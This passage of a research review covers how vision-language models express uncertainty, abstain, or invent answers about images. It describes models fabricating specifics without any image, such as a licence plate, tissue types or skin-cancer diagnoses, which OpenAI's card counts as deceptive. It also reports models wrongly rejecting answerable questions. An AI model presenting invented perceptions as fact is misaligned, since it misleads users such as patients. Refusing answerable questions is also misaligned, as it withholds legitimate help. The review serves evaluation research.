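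### Damaged photographs

Today's models can state a confidence, but it tends to stay high as the photo gets worse. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on 36 easy questions and 29 tricky ones. They added noise, blur or JPEG compression to the photos at five strengths. On the easy questions, average confidence was above accuracy for every model at every strength. Calibration error grew as the damage increased. The increase was slight for blur and compression on the easy questions, and clear for all three kinds of damage on the tricky ones. When asked what was on a sheep, GPT-4 Vision correctly named the ear tag with 95% confidence. After the researchers added moderate noise, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

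Declining to answer sometimes improved calibration. On blurred photos, GPT-4 Vision declined more often than the other two models and was better calibrated. Under noise, however, all three declined about equally often, but their calibration still differed. Eight of Gemini's refusals were safety blocks rather than abstentions, probably because the system misclassified a badly distorted picture as explicit content.

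Those models are now old, but *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) found a similar pattern in four models that take video and sound. The models labelled their confidence low, medium or high. They gave the label "high" to 17% of their wrong answers on clean inputs, and to 32% when the text, video and audio were all corrupted. Because all three were corrupted at once, the increase doesn't isolate the effect of corrupted video.

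Models aren't always overconfident. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which uses only text questions, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. It is an open question whether this carries over to blurred photos.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared stated and token confidence on the same answers, using two small open models and 100 photos of food with four possible names for each dish. The photos were compressed, blurred, darkened, overexposed, tilted, or shrunk and enlarged again, each at three strengths. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% under all 19 conditions. It was still 87% on the darkest photos, where accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, no better than guessing. The other model, SmolVLM, rarely gave a number.

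Qwen's token confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its stated confidence did. On the most overexposed photos, token confidence had an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.69 for stated confidence, and on the most heavily shrunken ones it had 0.95 against 0.50. These comparisons rest on 13 and 8 wrong answers, respectively. The paper's headline comparison, 0.92 against 0.49 on undamaged photos, is weaker than it looks because the model got only one of the 100 photos wrong. Both numbers therefore describe only where that answer fell in the confidence ranking.

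Qwen made many mistakes only on the darkest photos, where neither confidence score tracked them well (0.62 for token confidence and 0.68 for stated confidence). Average token confidence fell by less than 6 percentage points while accuracy fell by 77. Ferdous also tried temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts all confidence values by one factor, here fitted on clean photos. It cut the calibration error on clean photos from 0.090 to 0.002, but raised it from 0.650 to 0.756 on the darkest ones.

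When images are moderately damaged, a developer who can read the token probabilities could use them to withhold doubtful answers. Unless the developer builds this in, users see the same stated confidence of "90%" each time.

### Token against stated confidence

On ordinary, undamaged test images, token confidence is usually better than stated confidence at detecting errors, but with large exceptions. Dang and colleagues compared the two for seven models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For GPT-4o on MMBench, a general test, AUROC was 0.91 for token confidence and 0.70 for stated confidence. However, stated confidence was slightly better calibrated, with a calibration error of 6.0 points against 7.6.

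On MMMU-Pro, a much harder test with up to ten options per question, the order reversed for four of the five open models. InternVL2.5-4B's stated confidence scored 0.78, while its token confidence scored 0.32, far below chance, meaning that its token confidence tended to be higher when it was wrong. Part of the stated score may reflect formatting failures rather than doubt. The researchers recorded confidence as 50% when a reply left out the value or ignored the requested format, so a model that made formatting errors on hard questions would have appeared appropriately unsure.

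Dang and colleagues also trained a small formula to combine the two scores. On MMStar, another general test, the formula cut GPT-4o's calibration error to 7.7 points, from 21.7 for the better of the two original scores, but AUROC fell slightly, from 0.74 to 0.73. The formula corrected the overall level of confidence but did not make confidence more useful for telling wrong answers from right ones.

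### When repeated answers agree on a mistake

Asking a model the same question several times exposes a guess only if the answers vary, and a model that has misperceived the picture may misperceive it the same way each time. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is shown a bag and answers "pouch" every time. The semantic entropy of its answers is zero, the same as for a correct answer about a clear picture.

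To see how this happens, the researchers took questions from VILP that Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly. VILP's pictures contradict what the wording of the questions suggests. The researchers passed the model's final-layer visual tokens through the part of the network that normally picks words, and measured how definite the resulting words were. When the visual tokens pointed to definite words, the repeated answers mostly agreed, although all of them were wrong. Semantic entropy was high only when the visual tokens were vague.

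Their remedy is to disturb the picture a little. They add faint random noise to the image ten times, ask the same question about each copy, and group the answers by meaning. The score is the average difference in meaning between two answers drawn at random, with each group represented by its most typical answer:

visual semantic entropy = Σ_{k≠k′} w_k w_k′ d(k, k′)

Here *d* is the distance in meaning between the typical answers of groups *k* and *k′*. The researchers keep the question's wording fixed because rewording it changed the answers more than image noise did. A method that varies both therefore mostly measures sensitivity to wording.

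The table gives AUROC figures for separating right from wrong answers. All are for Qwen models, with 2 billion parameters in the first two rows and 7 billion in the others.

| Study and test | Token | Stated | Repeated answers | Repeated, with image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferdous, most overexposed | 0.91 | 0.69 | – | – |
| Ferdous, darkest | 0.62 | 0.68 | – | – |
| Dang and colleagues, MMBench | 0.90 | 0.46 | – | – |
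| Dang and colleagues, MMMU-Pro | 0.57 | 0.72 | – | – |
| Ta and colleagues, A-OKVQA | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Ta and colleagues, VILP | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

Token confidence does poorly in the last two rows, where it is measured by token entropy, possibly because the models answered in their own words and token entropy reflects doubt about phrasing as well as doubt about the picture. Adding noise helps on both tests, but 0.65 is still a weak score. On VILP, noise barely helped a second model, Gemma 3, which went from 0.660 to 0.665.

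It is also unclear how much of the improvement reflects doubt about what the picture shows. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions that need common knowledge, the same grouping method scored 0.711 without noise. Adding noise only to the objects mentioned in the question or answer raised this to 0.791, but adding it everywhere else instead still raised it to 0.752. About half of the gain therefore seems to come from general instability, and the rest from doubt about the relevant part of the image.

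### Inviting the model to decline

A developer can also let the model decline to answer instead of asking it for a numerical confidence score. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* (Wang and Nalisnick, 2026) is the published version of the study that used galaxies and random lines. In its main experiment, the researchers damaged 1,000 photos of animals and vehicles with noise, blur, pixelation or overlaid patterns, and asked six models to sort them into ten categories. With the plain prompt, accuracy fell steadily as the damage increased, although some of the larger models declined the worst images without being asked. The researchers then added one sentence telling the model to answer "unknown" if it found the image too ambiguous to classify. With that sentence, the models declined more images as the damage grew, and their accuracy on the rest stayed far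 higher than with the plain prompt, close to perfect in several settings.

This is a large gain from one sentence of prompt, and it suggests that much usable doubt goes unexpressed under the ordinary prompt. It also reduces coverage.

Wang and Nalisnick next tested images that fit none of the permitted categories. One set mixed 1,800 photos that fitted one of the ten categories with 1,200 that did not. The other mixed 1,000 real heart traces with 500 drawings of random lines. The figures below for the share of usable images declined are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

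| Model | Unrelated photos declined | Usable photos declined | Random lines declined | Real heart traces declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 72% | under 1% | 31% | 7% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 76% | 2% | 99% | under 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 97% | 1% | 97% | 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 99% | 2% | 100% | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 2% | 100% | 89% |

On everyday photos the newer models come close to ideal behaviour. On heart traces, the two strongest models in the table answered "unknown" for all the random lines, but also for most of the real traces. Wang and Nalisnick call this over-rejection. It may be, but the prompt also allowed "unknown" for a trace that the model could not classify as normal or abnormal, and a general-purpose model may well lack that ability. Forcing the models to classify the real traces they declined would help settle this. If they did no better than chance, "unknown" was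 probably an honest answer.

The wording of the prompt matters for older models. Qwen 2 7B declined 22% of the unrelated photos when told to give only a category, and 92% when told to describe the image before answering. The newer models declined nearly as well without writing a description.

To get a graded score out of a yes-or-no decision, Wang and Nalisnick asked the models to describe each image 20 times. They converted the captions into vectors and calculated

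caption diversity = 1 − average cosine similarity between pairs of captions

which is close to zero when the captions all mean much the same. Captions became more varied as the damage increased, and they varied more for the images that a model declined than for those it classified. The captioning prompt never mentioned declining, so this is some evidence that "unknown" reflected trouble in making out the image and was not just a habitual phrase. It isn't conclusive, because visible noise could separately cause both the odd captions and the declining.

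None of this worked on the 5,000 galaxy images. The models rarely declined, and their captions were no more varied for galaxies whose shape human annotators had disputed. The researchers also computed a confidence score by sampling the answer several times and averaging, but it did not reflect the disagreement either. They suspect that the models know too little astronomy to see what is ambiguous about a galaxy. A model can't doubt whether a faint smear is a spiral arm unless it recognises that it might be one. If they are right, permission to decline will be least useful for specialised images, where a layperson is also least able to spot a mistake.

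### Prediction sets on clean benchmarks

Conformal prediction has a formal guarantee, which the other scores lack. Azad and colleagues applied it to 18 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, aiming for sets that contain the right answer 90% of the time. The sets mostly met this target, with shortfalls on the harder tests, but their size varied widely. With the scoring rule from the medicine label example, InternVL3 8B's sets averaged 1.0 answers on ScienceQA, a benchmark of school science questions, and 6.8 out of ten on MMMU-Pro. A set that large reflects the model's uncertainty honestly but does little to narrow down the answer.

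Larger models generally produced smaller sets, and Azad and colleagues conclude that models that know more also know better what they don't know. Smaller sets are weak evidence for this, because a more accurate model usually gives the right answer a higher probability, which alone shrinks the sets. Between the 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 VL, the average set shrank from 4.0 answers to 3.6, but accuracy also rose from 43% to 56%. Showing that larger models are better at recognizing what they don't know would require comparing models of equal accuracy.

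The benchmark also doesn't test the images that matter most here, which are those that have been deliberately damaged or that come from a different source than the calibration images. The researchers calibrated on one half of each dataset and tested on the other. At least one of the prompts told the model to guess if it was uncertain.

Most companies behind closed models, including Google and Anthropic, do not release token probabilities, so outside researchers studying several of the most widely used models have to rely on the confidence a model states or on repeated answers. Azad and colleagues asked these models to write out a likelihood for each answer option. They checked this substitute on GPT-4o-mini, for which both kinds of number are available. The correlation between the written likelihoods and the token probabilities averaged 0.29 over five benchmarks and was 0.04 on MMMU-Pro.

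### A bad photo is not the same as a wrong answer

The most realistic recent test, *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses photos taken by blind people and the questions they asked about them. It separates clean examples from those where the image was poor, the question was unclear, or the two did not match. Semantic entropy distinguished poor images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.85 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.81 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a current model. VL-Uncertainty, which was designed for images and alters both the picture and the question, scored only 0.61 and 0.51 for the same two models.

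Those figures measure whether a score is higher for bad inputs, which is easier than detecting wrong answers. Wang and colleagues therefore also took clean examples, damaged the image or the question, and looked at the cases where a right answer turned into a wrong one. A score that tracks errors should rise more in those cases than in the others, but the connection was generally weak.

They also found that some scores that seemed to detect uncertainty may have been measuring the length of the reply. If a model writes longer replies about blurred photos, a score that increases with length will appear to detect blur.

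A score that detects poor photos is still useful to a blind person trying to read a medicine bottle, because an app could use it to prompt them to take another picture. It offers much less protection when the photo looks fine but the model has misread the dose.

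## Tests with photographs that do not contain the answer

The most direct test of whether a model admits what it can't see is to ask it questions that can't be answered from a photograph and count how often it declines to answer.

*MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) put 12,158 unanswerable questions about 2,334 images to 28 models. The models declined 21.3% of them on average, and the highest scorer, Llama 3.2 90B, declined 55.3%. Because the test included no answerable questions, a program that always printed "I can't tell" would have scored 100%.

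Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples of honest refusals raised the share of MoHoBench questions it declined from 29% to 99%. The average score for its explanations fell from 7.0 to 3.1 out of 10, where 1 to 3 means that the model gave no reason. The model still answered other questions, and its accuracy on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with figures, fell by only one percentage point. But MMMU questions look very different from those in MoHoBench, so the model may have learned to recognise a style of question without getting better at noticing what a picture lacks.

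Matched pairs guard against this. MM-UPD, an earlier benchmark, uses a measure called dual accuracy, which Hasanov and colleagues describe: a pair counts only if the model answers the solvable question correctly and abstains on its unsolvable twin. Always declining scores zero, and so does always answering. Suppose a model declines at random with probability *q*, whatever the picture contains, and is right in a share *a* of the cases it answers. Its expected score is

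dual accuracy = a(1 − q)q ≤ a/4

so a model that ignores the evidence can't get above 25%.

### Taking the answer out of the picture

To build such pairs, researchers need pictures that lack a particular piece of evidence, and each way of making them has its own weakness.

One way to make such a test is to paint the evidence out of a photo. Chandu and colleagues did this for part of CertainlyUncertain, their dataset of 178,000 questions about 95,800 images. For one group of photos, GPT-4 picked out an object that mattered to a question, one program outlined it, and another filled the hole with plausible background. GPT-4V, a version that accepts images, then wrote a question that could be answered only from the original photo. A model could learn to spot the retouching instead of the missing object, so the researchers also painted out irrelevant objects, which left the question answerable.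 They report that performance changed little, so they left these controls out of the dataset. The expected reply is also a problem, because if the question is about the colour of a mug that has been painted out, "there is no mug" is a better answer than "I don't know".

More than half of CertainlyUncertain uses unedited photos. GPT-4 was given a detailed description of each photo and wrote one answerable and one unanswerable question about it. Because both questions share a photo, a model can't tell from the photo alone which one is unanswerable. It might be able to tell from the wording, since questions about the future or people's motives tend to sound speculative. Chandu and colleagues found that the models of the time rarely said "I don't know" to the unanswerable questions, and were less confident when they did than when they made up an answer. GPT-4V even failed on unanswerable questions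 it had written itself.

Replacing the original photograph with an unrelated one takes less work, but the mismatch may be obvious. If a model declines to read a dose from a photo of a beach, the test shows only that the model can tell the photo isn't of a medicine label.

In a false-premise test, the image is unaltered, but the question refers to something the image does not show. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) asked how one result in a bar chart compared with "the benchmark line", although the chart had no reference line. The model should correct the question, which takes a different skill from admitting that a label is too blurred to read.

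Tripathi (2026), in *VB*, avoided digital editing by photographing each of 100 scenes twice, for example after moving closer to a sign or shifting whatever blocked the view. Each scene also has two opposite questions, such as whether a serial number is readable and whether it is unreadable. Changing either the photo or the question reverses the right answer, and changing both restores it, so a model has to attend to both. Six of the nine models followed changes in the question better than changes in the photo. The main items have definite answers, so they test whether a model notices that a number is unreadable, but not whether it would admit this when asked for the number.

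Ordinary photographs also have natural gaps, such as distant signs, half-hidden objects and things cut off by the frame. These gaps show no traces of editing, but someone has to decide what a careful viewer could make out, and viewers disagree.

Which items researchers keep can matter as much as how they make them. Zhu and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of five strong models had tried to answer it, so the low average of 21.3% is partly a result of that selection. A third of their questions are subjective or philosophical, such as whether a scene of elephants at the water evokes the interconnectedness of all living things. Most models gave an opinion on these, which is not really a failure to admit that they couldn't see something.

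One of their experiments does test how models respond when an image is harder to see. They added noise to the images for 1,000 of the questions and found that five models generally declined to answer less often. The researchers suspect that a noisy picture still contains enough recognisable fragments to make a model overconfident. Reducing the contrast had mixed effects.

### Which gaps models notice

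Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, compared many ways a question can be unanswerable within one benchmark, MM-AQA. It has 2,079 items based on science exam questions with figures and on long documents, and the researchers used 22 different alterations to make answerable items unanswerable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Qwen 2.5 32B, given an ordinary prompt that left them free to abstain, did so on between 1% and 5% of the unanswerable exam questions and between 2% and 17% of the unanswerable document questions.

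When a sterner prompt spelled out the consequences of a wrong answer, Sonnet's abstention recall on the exam questions rose from 1% to 42%, and GPT-5's from 5% to 37%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by one percentage point for Sonnet and 6.5 for GPT-5. Adding a second copy of the model to check each answer raised Sonnet's recall to as high as 92%, but Sonnet then answered only 39% of the answerable exam questions correctly.

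The breakdown by type of gap comes from Sonnet 4.5 alone, with the stern prompt and instructions to reason step by step.

| Source | What the researchers changed | Items | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam figures | Rewrote the question to ask for something the figure can't show | 65 | 78% |
| Exam figures | Made several answers equally defensible | 48 | 46% |
| Exam figures | Blurred, darkened or partly covered the figure | 60 | 43% |
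| Exam figures | Masked or cropped the figure | 80 | 26% |
| Documents | Hid, blurred or masked the relevant evidence | 354 | 86% |
| Documents | Corrupted numbers or tables | 196 | 71% |
| Documents | Asked about a period the document doesn't cover | 54 | 65% |
| Documents | Added a note that contradicts the document | 85 | 38% |

Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models abstain when evidence is absent but try to reconcile evidence that is degraded or contradictory. This fits the document results well but the exam figures less well, because masking and cropping, which remove evidence, produced the least abstention. Black rectangles covered at least 70% of some of those figures. The researchers think a sensible-sounding question leads the model to work with whatever fragments remain, while a broken question is easier to recognize. The answer options may also encourage the model to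 answer, as they would a student who couldn't see the figure.

The contradictory notes are a doubtful test of abstention. Each note adds a false statement at the end but leaves the original evidence intact. A model that trusts the document over a stray note and answers accordingly is arguably right, but MM-AQA counts this as a failure.

SciFigBench, a benchmark by Oamen and colleagues, includes a cleaner test of what models can see. The researchers took 250 charts from scientific papers and, in 228 of them, blurred one piece of text that could not be inferred from the rest of the chart. They then asked about the blurred text without mentioning that anything had changed. In one chart the blurred label was "Academic Funding", and GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", a category that appears nowhere in the chart.

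Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged the unreadable text in 71% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 8%, although the two were almost equally good at describing intact charts. GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer in 96% of cases (a reply could count as both an admission and an answer). When the prompt only asked for a description of the chart, GPT-5.2 mentioned the unreadable text more often, in 23% of cases, so a direct question may make it more likely to answer. Gemini mentioned the text less often in descriptions, in 59% of cases.

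GPT-5.2 did far better when asked for something that charts like these don't contain, such as the statistical significance of a difference. It scored 0.92 out of 1 on these questions, with half marks for hedging. A test made up only of such questions would have made it look very good at admitting ignorance, but its ability to recognize what sort of information a chart lacks didn't help it to report a smudge.

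### When the label leaks

A matched pair works only if the missing evidence is the only difference between its two halves. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, checked three older benchmarks for other clues. They fed each item to Qwen2.5-VL-7B with either the image or the question removed, and recorded the model's activations just before it would have replied. They then used a small classifier to predict from these activations whether the full question was answerable. If the benchmarks contained no other clues, the classifier should have done little better than guessing.

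| Benchmark | Accuracy from question and options | Accuracy from image alone | Most predictable part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD | 90.2% | 54.4% | 99.8%, from the text, where the right option is missing |
| TUBench | 68.7% | 60.9% | 99.7%, from the image, for tables |
| UNK-VQA | 54.0% | 52.6% | 61.5%, from the text, where an object is masked |
| VAD-R (their own) | 48.2% | 47.6% | 50.0%, from the text, for reading signs and symbols |

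TUBench's makers blanked out table cells to make questions unanswerable, so the classifier could learn that a blank cell meant "unanswerable" without knowing the question. MM-UPD's makers deleted options or used standard phrases, which left traces in the text. In the relevant part of UNK-VQA, 61.5% of the questions are unanswerable, so the classifier's 61.5% matches what it would get by always guessing "unanswerable" and does not indicate a leak.

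A leak doesn't prove that the models tested on a benchmark exploited it. A model seeing the tables for the first time hasn't learned what blank cells signify there. The leak does more damage when developers train on such data, because the easiest thing for a model to learn is to decline whenever a cell is blank, even if the question is about a different cell. The model would then score well on more questions of the same kind. He and Chen did not report an audit of CertainlyUncertain, whose painted-over images might carry a similar signal.

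### VAD-R

The VAD-R benchmark, by He and Chen, is an attempt to avoid these leaks. It uses unedited photographs, with questions about counting, colours and other attributes, object positions, and text. A large Qwen model wrote the questions and a reasoned explanation for each, and 30,386 passed initial checks. The researchers then trained a classifier to guess from the wording alone whether a question was answerable, and discarded the questions it classified easily. Of the 8,357 left, 4,066 were supposedly unanswerable. A second model, Qwen3.6-27B, checked these against the photographs and passed 926. An equal number of answerable questions brought the total to 1,852, of which 300 form the test set.

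The information is missing for reasons common in everyday photos. In 52% of the unanswerable questions, the relevant thing is too small or lacks detail, and in 44% it is hidden or otherwise not visible. (A question can have more than one label.) One question asks for the number on a distant blue billboard.

He and Chen tested each model in two ways. In direct answering, they gave the model only the photo and the question. In explicit judgement, they asked the model whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image, and allowed only "yes" or "no". The table shows six of the eleven models and the averages for each group.

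| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions when asked directly | Judged unanswerable questions unanswerable | Judged answerable questions unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0% | 60% | 26% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 23% | 97% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 22% | 86% | 7% |
| **Average of eight open models** | **11.4%** | **78.0%** | **22.8%** |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22% | 97% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 99% | 62% |
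| GPT-5.4-mini | 12% | 89% | 10% |
| **Average of three closed models** | **16.3%** | **94.9%** | **31.6%** |

When asked to answer directly, the models hardly ever declined an answerable question, but they also answered most of the unanswerable ones. They did worst on counting, where no model abstained on more than 13% of the unanswerable questions. When asked outright whether the photograph contained the answer, the same models recognised most of the cases where it did not.

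The closed models' average recall of 94.9% on the unanswerable questions overstates their ability, since they also rejected about 32% of the answerable ones. This false abstention rate varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected nearly all the unanswerable questions, but also 62% of the answerable ones. GPT-5.4-mini caught fewer of the unanswerable questions but wrongly rejected only 10% of the answerable ones. Subtracting false abstention from recall gives 37 points for Haiku and 79 for GPT-5.4-mini, so Haiku was much worse at telling the two kinds of question apart, despite having the highest recall.

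He and Chen argue that models register the lack of evidence but fail to act on it. They support this with a probe of two models' activations and use it to design a training method, Rep2Act. The behavioural results alone, like Wang and Nalisnick's, suggest that a model that doesn't mention a gap may still detect it when prompted.

### How far to trust the result

The test set has only 150 unanswerable questions, so a score of 12% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, and a score of 22% has one of nearly seven. The ranking of the closed models in direct answering is therefore uncertain. The difference between the two ways of asking is at least 49 points for every model, which is too large for sampling error to explain.

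Models wrote the questions and checked the labels, so some labels are bound to be wrong. One person reviewed 100 of the test questions, confirming 93, rejecting six and finding one borderline. If, pessimistically, half of the reviewed questions were labelled unanswerable and all seven problems were among them, about 14% of those labels would be doubtful. A perfect model might then abstain on only 86% of the questions labelled unanswerable, which is still far above 16%.

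Qwen3.6-27B's results are harder to interpret because it approved the unanswerable questions, judged whether each model's direct reply was an abstention, and also took the test. Its 97% in explicit judgement is therefore partly circular, since it was repeating its own earlier verdicts. But Gemini 3.8 Flash, which didn't help build the test, did equally well, and GPT-5.4-mini scored only slightly lower.

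Its role as judge may also have made direct replies look less cautious than they were. It could only mark "yes" or "no" for whether a reply refused to answer for lack of evidence, so a hedged reply such as "probably six, but the reflection is too blurred to be sure" would presumably count as an ordinary answer. He and Chen don't report how many replies hedged in this way.

The absence of leaks is also less certain than the audit suggests. The classifier that filtered the questions and the one that audited the final set both used activations from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so a classifier using another model's activations might detect clues that these two missed. Subtle clues would also be much harder to detect in VAD-R, where the audit classifier had only about 240 examples to learn from at a time, compared with about 12,000 for MM-UPD.

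He and Chen discarded questions whose wording revealed that they were unanswerable, and kept unanswerable questions that sound normal. This makes the test demanding, and the models might decline more often on an ordinary mix of unanswerable questions. The closed models were also the smaller, cheaper versions that each company offers, so the percentages may not hold for the most capable ones.

### When a guess is acceptable

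VAD-R counts every answer to an unanswerable question as a mistake, but people often answer such questions. If a friend looking at a holiday photo asks how many boats are in the harbour, "about a dozen" is a good reply even if a pier hides some of them. "I cannot determine the number of boats" would be accurate but less helpful.

The two prompts in VAD-R also set different standards. "How many boats are there?" can be answered with a best estimate, while the other prompt asks whether a viewer can *reliably* answer. A sensible person might say "about a dozen" to the first and "no" to the second without contradiction. Part of the gap between 16% and 95% may therefore come from a reasonable reading of the prompts, rather than from models failing to act on doubts they recognize.

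The accuracy of the guesses also matters under the reject rule. In SciFigBench, when models answered questions about blurred text that could not be inferred from the rest of the chart, they were right only 5% to 14% of the time. Even at 14%, guessing raises the expected score only if the penalty for a mistake is less than about a sixth of the reward for a right answer. The benchmark also has 215 charts where the blurred text can be inferred, for instance from the spacing of numbers on an axis. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered questions about these charts, it was right 66% of the time, so guessing would raise the expected score even if the penalty were nearly twice the reward.

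Neither figure justifies presenting a guess as something read from the image, as GPT-5.2 did with "Customer Support". A better test would score guesses that the model labels as guesses separately from those it doesn't. It would also state the penalty for a mistake, as Kalai and colleagues propose.

MM-AQA's stern prompt includes a warning about wrong answers that gives some indication of their consequences. Even with this warning, Sonnet 4.5 answered 58% of the unanswerable exam questions, GPT-5 63% and Qwen 82%, which suggests that casual wording explains only part of the problem.

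## Tests with no image at all

If someone asks a model "What is the dose on this label?" without attaching an image, any number or colour it reports is an invention. People can disagree about what a careful viewer could make out in a photograph, but when there is no photograph, testers don't need annotators to decide which questions are unanswerable. There are also no retouched pixels for the model to detect.

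### Phantom-0

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this kind called Phantom-0. Its 200 questions are split evenly among 20 categories, including X-rays, licence plates, circuit diagrams and paintings. The researchers sent each question as plain text, usually with nothing added, to versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, among others, through their APIs. They call it a mirage when a model answers as if it could see the image, with no sign of doubt. On average, the models did this over 60% of the time.

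The invented answers were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and both listed structures that supposedly identified the tissue.

Mirages became more common when the researchers told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, with most models producing them 90% to 100% of the time. Developers add such instructions to keep answers tied to the picture. The companies' chat apps detected the missing image more often than the APIs did, which the researchers attribute to extra safeguards. But typing "Number of attachments: 1" before the question raised the apps' mirage rates to similar levels.

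The 60% figure depends on how the researchers counted. They had GPT-5 check only whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. Every other reply counted as a mirage, including any that answered in general terms without describing an image. The researchers reduced this problem by adding "Answer based on the image" to questions that also made sense without one, such as what phase the moon is in.

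In a separate experiment, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any image. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named a disease more often. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Someone whose photo of a mole failed to upload could therefore get a diagnosis of skin cancer.

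This experiment tested only one model, and every prompt falsely said it had one attachment. Asadi and colleagues describe the result as a skew towards alarming interpretations. A simpler explanation is that medical images published with a diagnosis mostly show disease, so a model that continues text plausibly will tend to name a disease.

### Right answers without pictures

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six standard benchmarks, three of them medical. Four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. The test is a poor measure of honesty because most of the prompts required the model to select an answer, but it shows that a correct answer is weak evidence that a model used the image.

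The 70% to 80% also includes lucky guesses. On VQA-RAD, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, a model that scored 70% with the scans could guess at random without them and still score about 50%, which is 71% of its original accuracy. The researchers published raw counts for three of the other benchmarks, which make it possible to subtract chance. The last column below compares each model's margin over random guessing without images to its margin with them, assuming four options per question on MMMU-Pro and five on the others.

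| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

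Gemini 3 Pro depended on the images much more than the headline figure suggests. On the two science and medicine tests at the bottom of the table, its gain from seeing the images was larger than its score without them, although Asadi and colleagues state that this never happened. The counts may come from runs with a different prompt. In another of their experiments, just naming the benchmark raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy.

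Even after subtracting chance, the models answered many questions correctly from the text alone. Some questions include a patient's history, some have implausible wrong options, and some may have been in the training data. To test how well a model could do with only such clues, the researchers trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading vision-language models and, by more than 10% on average, radiologists.

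Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the models under comparison can answer without the image. With three models, this deleted about three quarters of each of the three benchmarks in the table. Chance alone would delete many questions, because if three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. The method also tends to keep questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, since every model gets those wrong without the image. On the cleaned MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is worse than guessing. The researchers say that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

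### Whether a mirage is just a guess

The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt to tell GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed, and asked for a best guess with a reason. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. GPT-5.1 did better without the added sentence in 23 of the 30 MMMU-Pro subjects, worse in five and equally well in two, a split too uneven to be chance.

Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in two ways. When it is told that the image is missing, it guesses cautiously from the question. Otherwise, it behaves as though it has an image and uses hidden patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. If they are right, a mirage is closer to a sincere mistake than to a bluff, and rewarding candour might not help much, because the model would have no doubts to report.

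The experiment doesn't establish this, because the two prompts differ in more than the information they give about the image. The guessing prompt also requires a written reason, and it contradicts the instruction immediately before it, which is to answer from the image. Either difference could reduce accuracy.

Memorization is another possible explanation, since these benchmarks are public. A model that saw some of the questions in training may recall the answers better when the prompt resembles the original. Adding a sentence about a missing image reduces that resemblance. Adding the benchmark's name increases it, and this raised accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro.

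Another possible explanation is that inventing an image helps the model to think. Describing the slide that would typically go with a question is a reasonable way to work out the most likely answer, and a model told to guess may skip this step. A researcher could test this by telling the model that the image is missing and asking it to imagine the most likely one before answering. If accuracy recovered, a separate mode would not be needed to explain the results. Asadi and colleagues tried the comparison only on GPT-5.1, and they describe their account of the mechanism as inferential.

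### OpenAI's missing-image test

OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's safety report on the model. Some tasks left out something essential, such as the image that a question was about. Others were coding jobs that needed network access the model didn't have, or relied on a search tool that returned only errors.

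To test the result, OpenAI removed all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. It classified 9% of the replies from GPT-5's reasoning version as deceptive, compared with 87% for its predecessor, o3.

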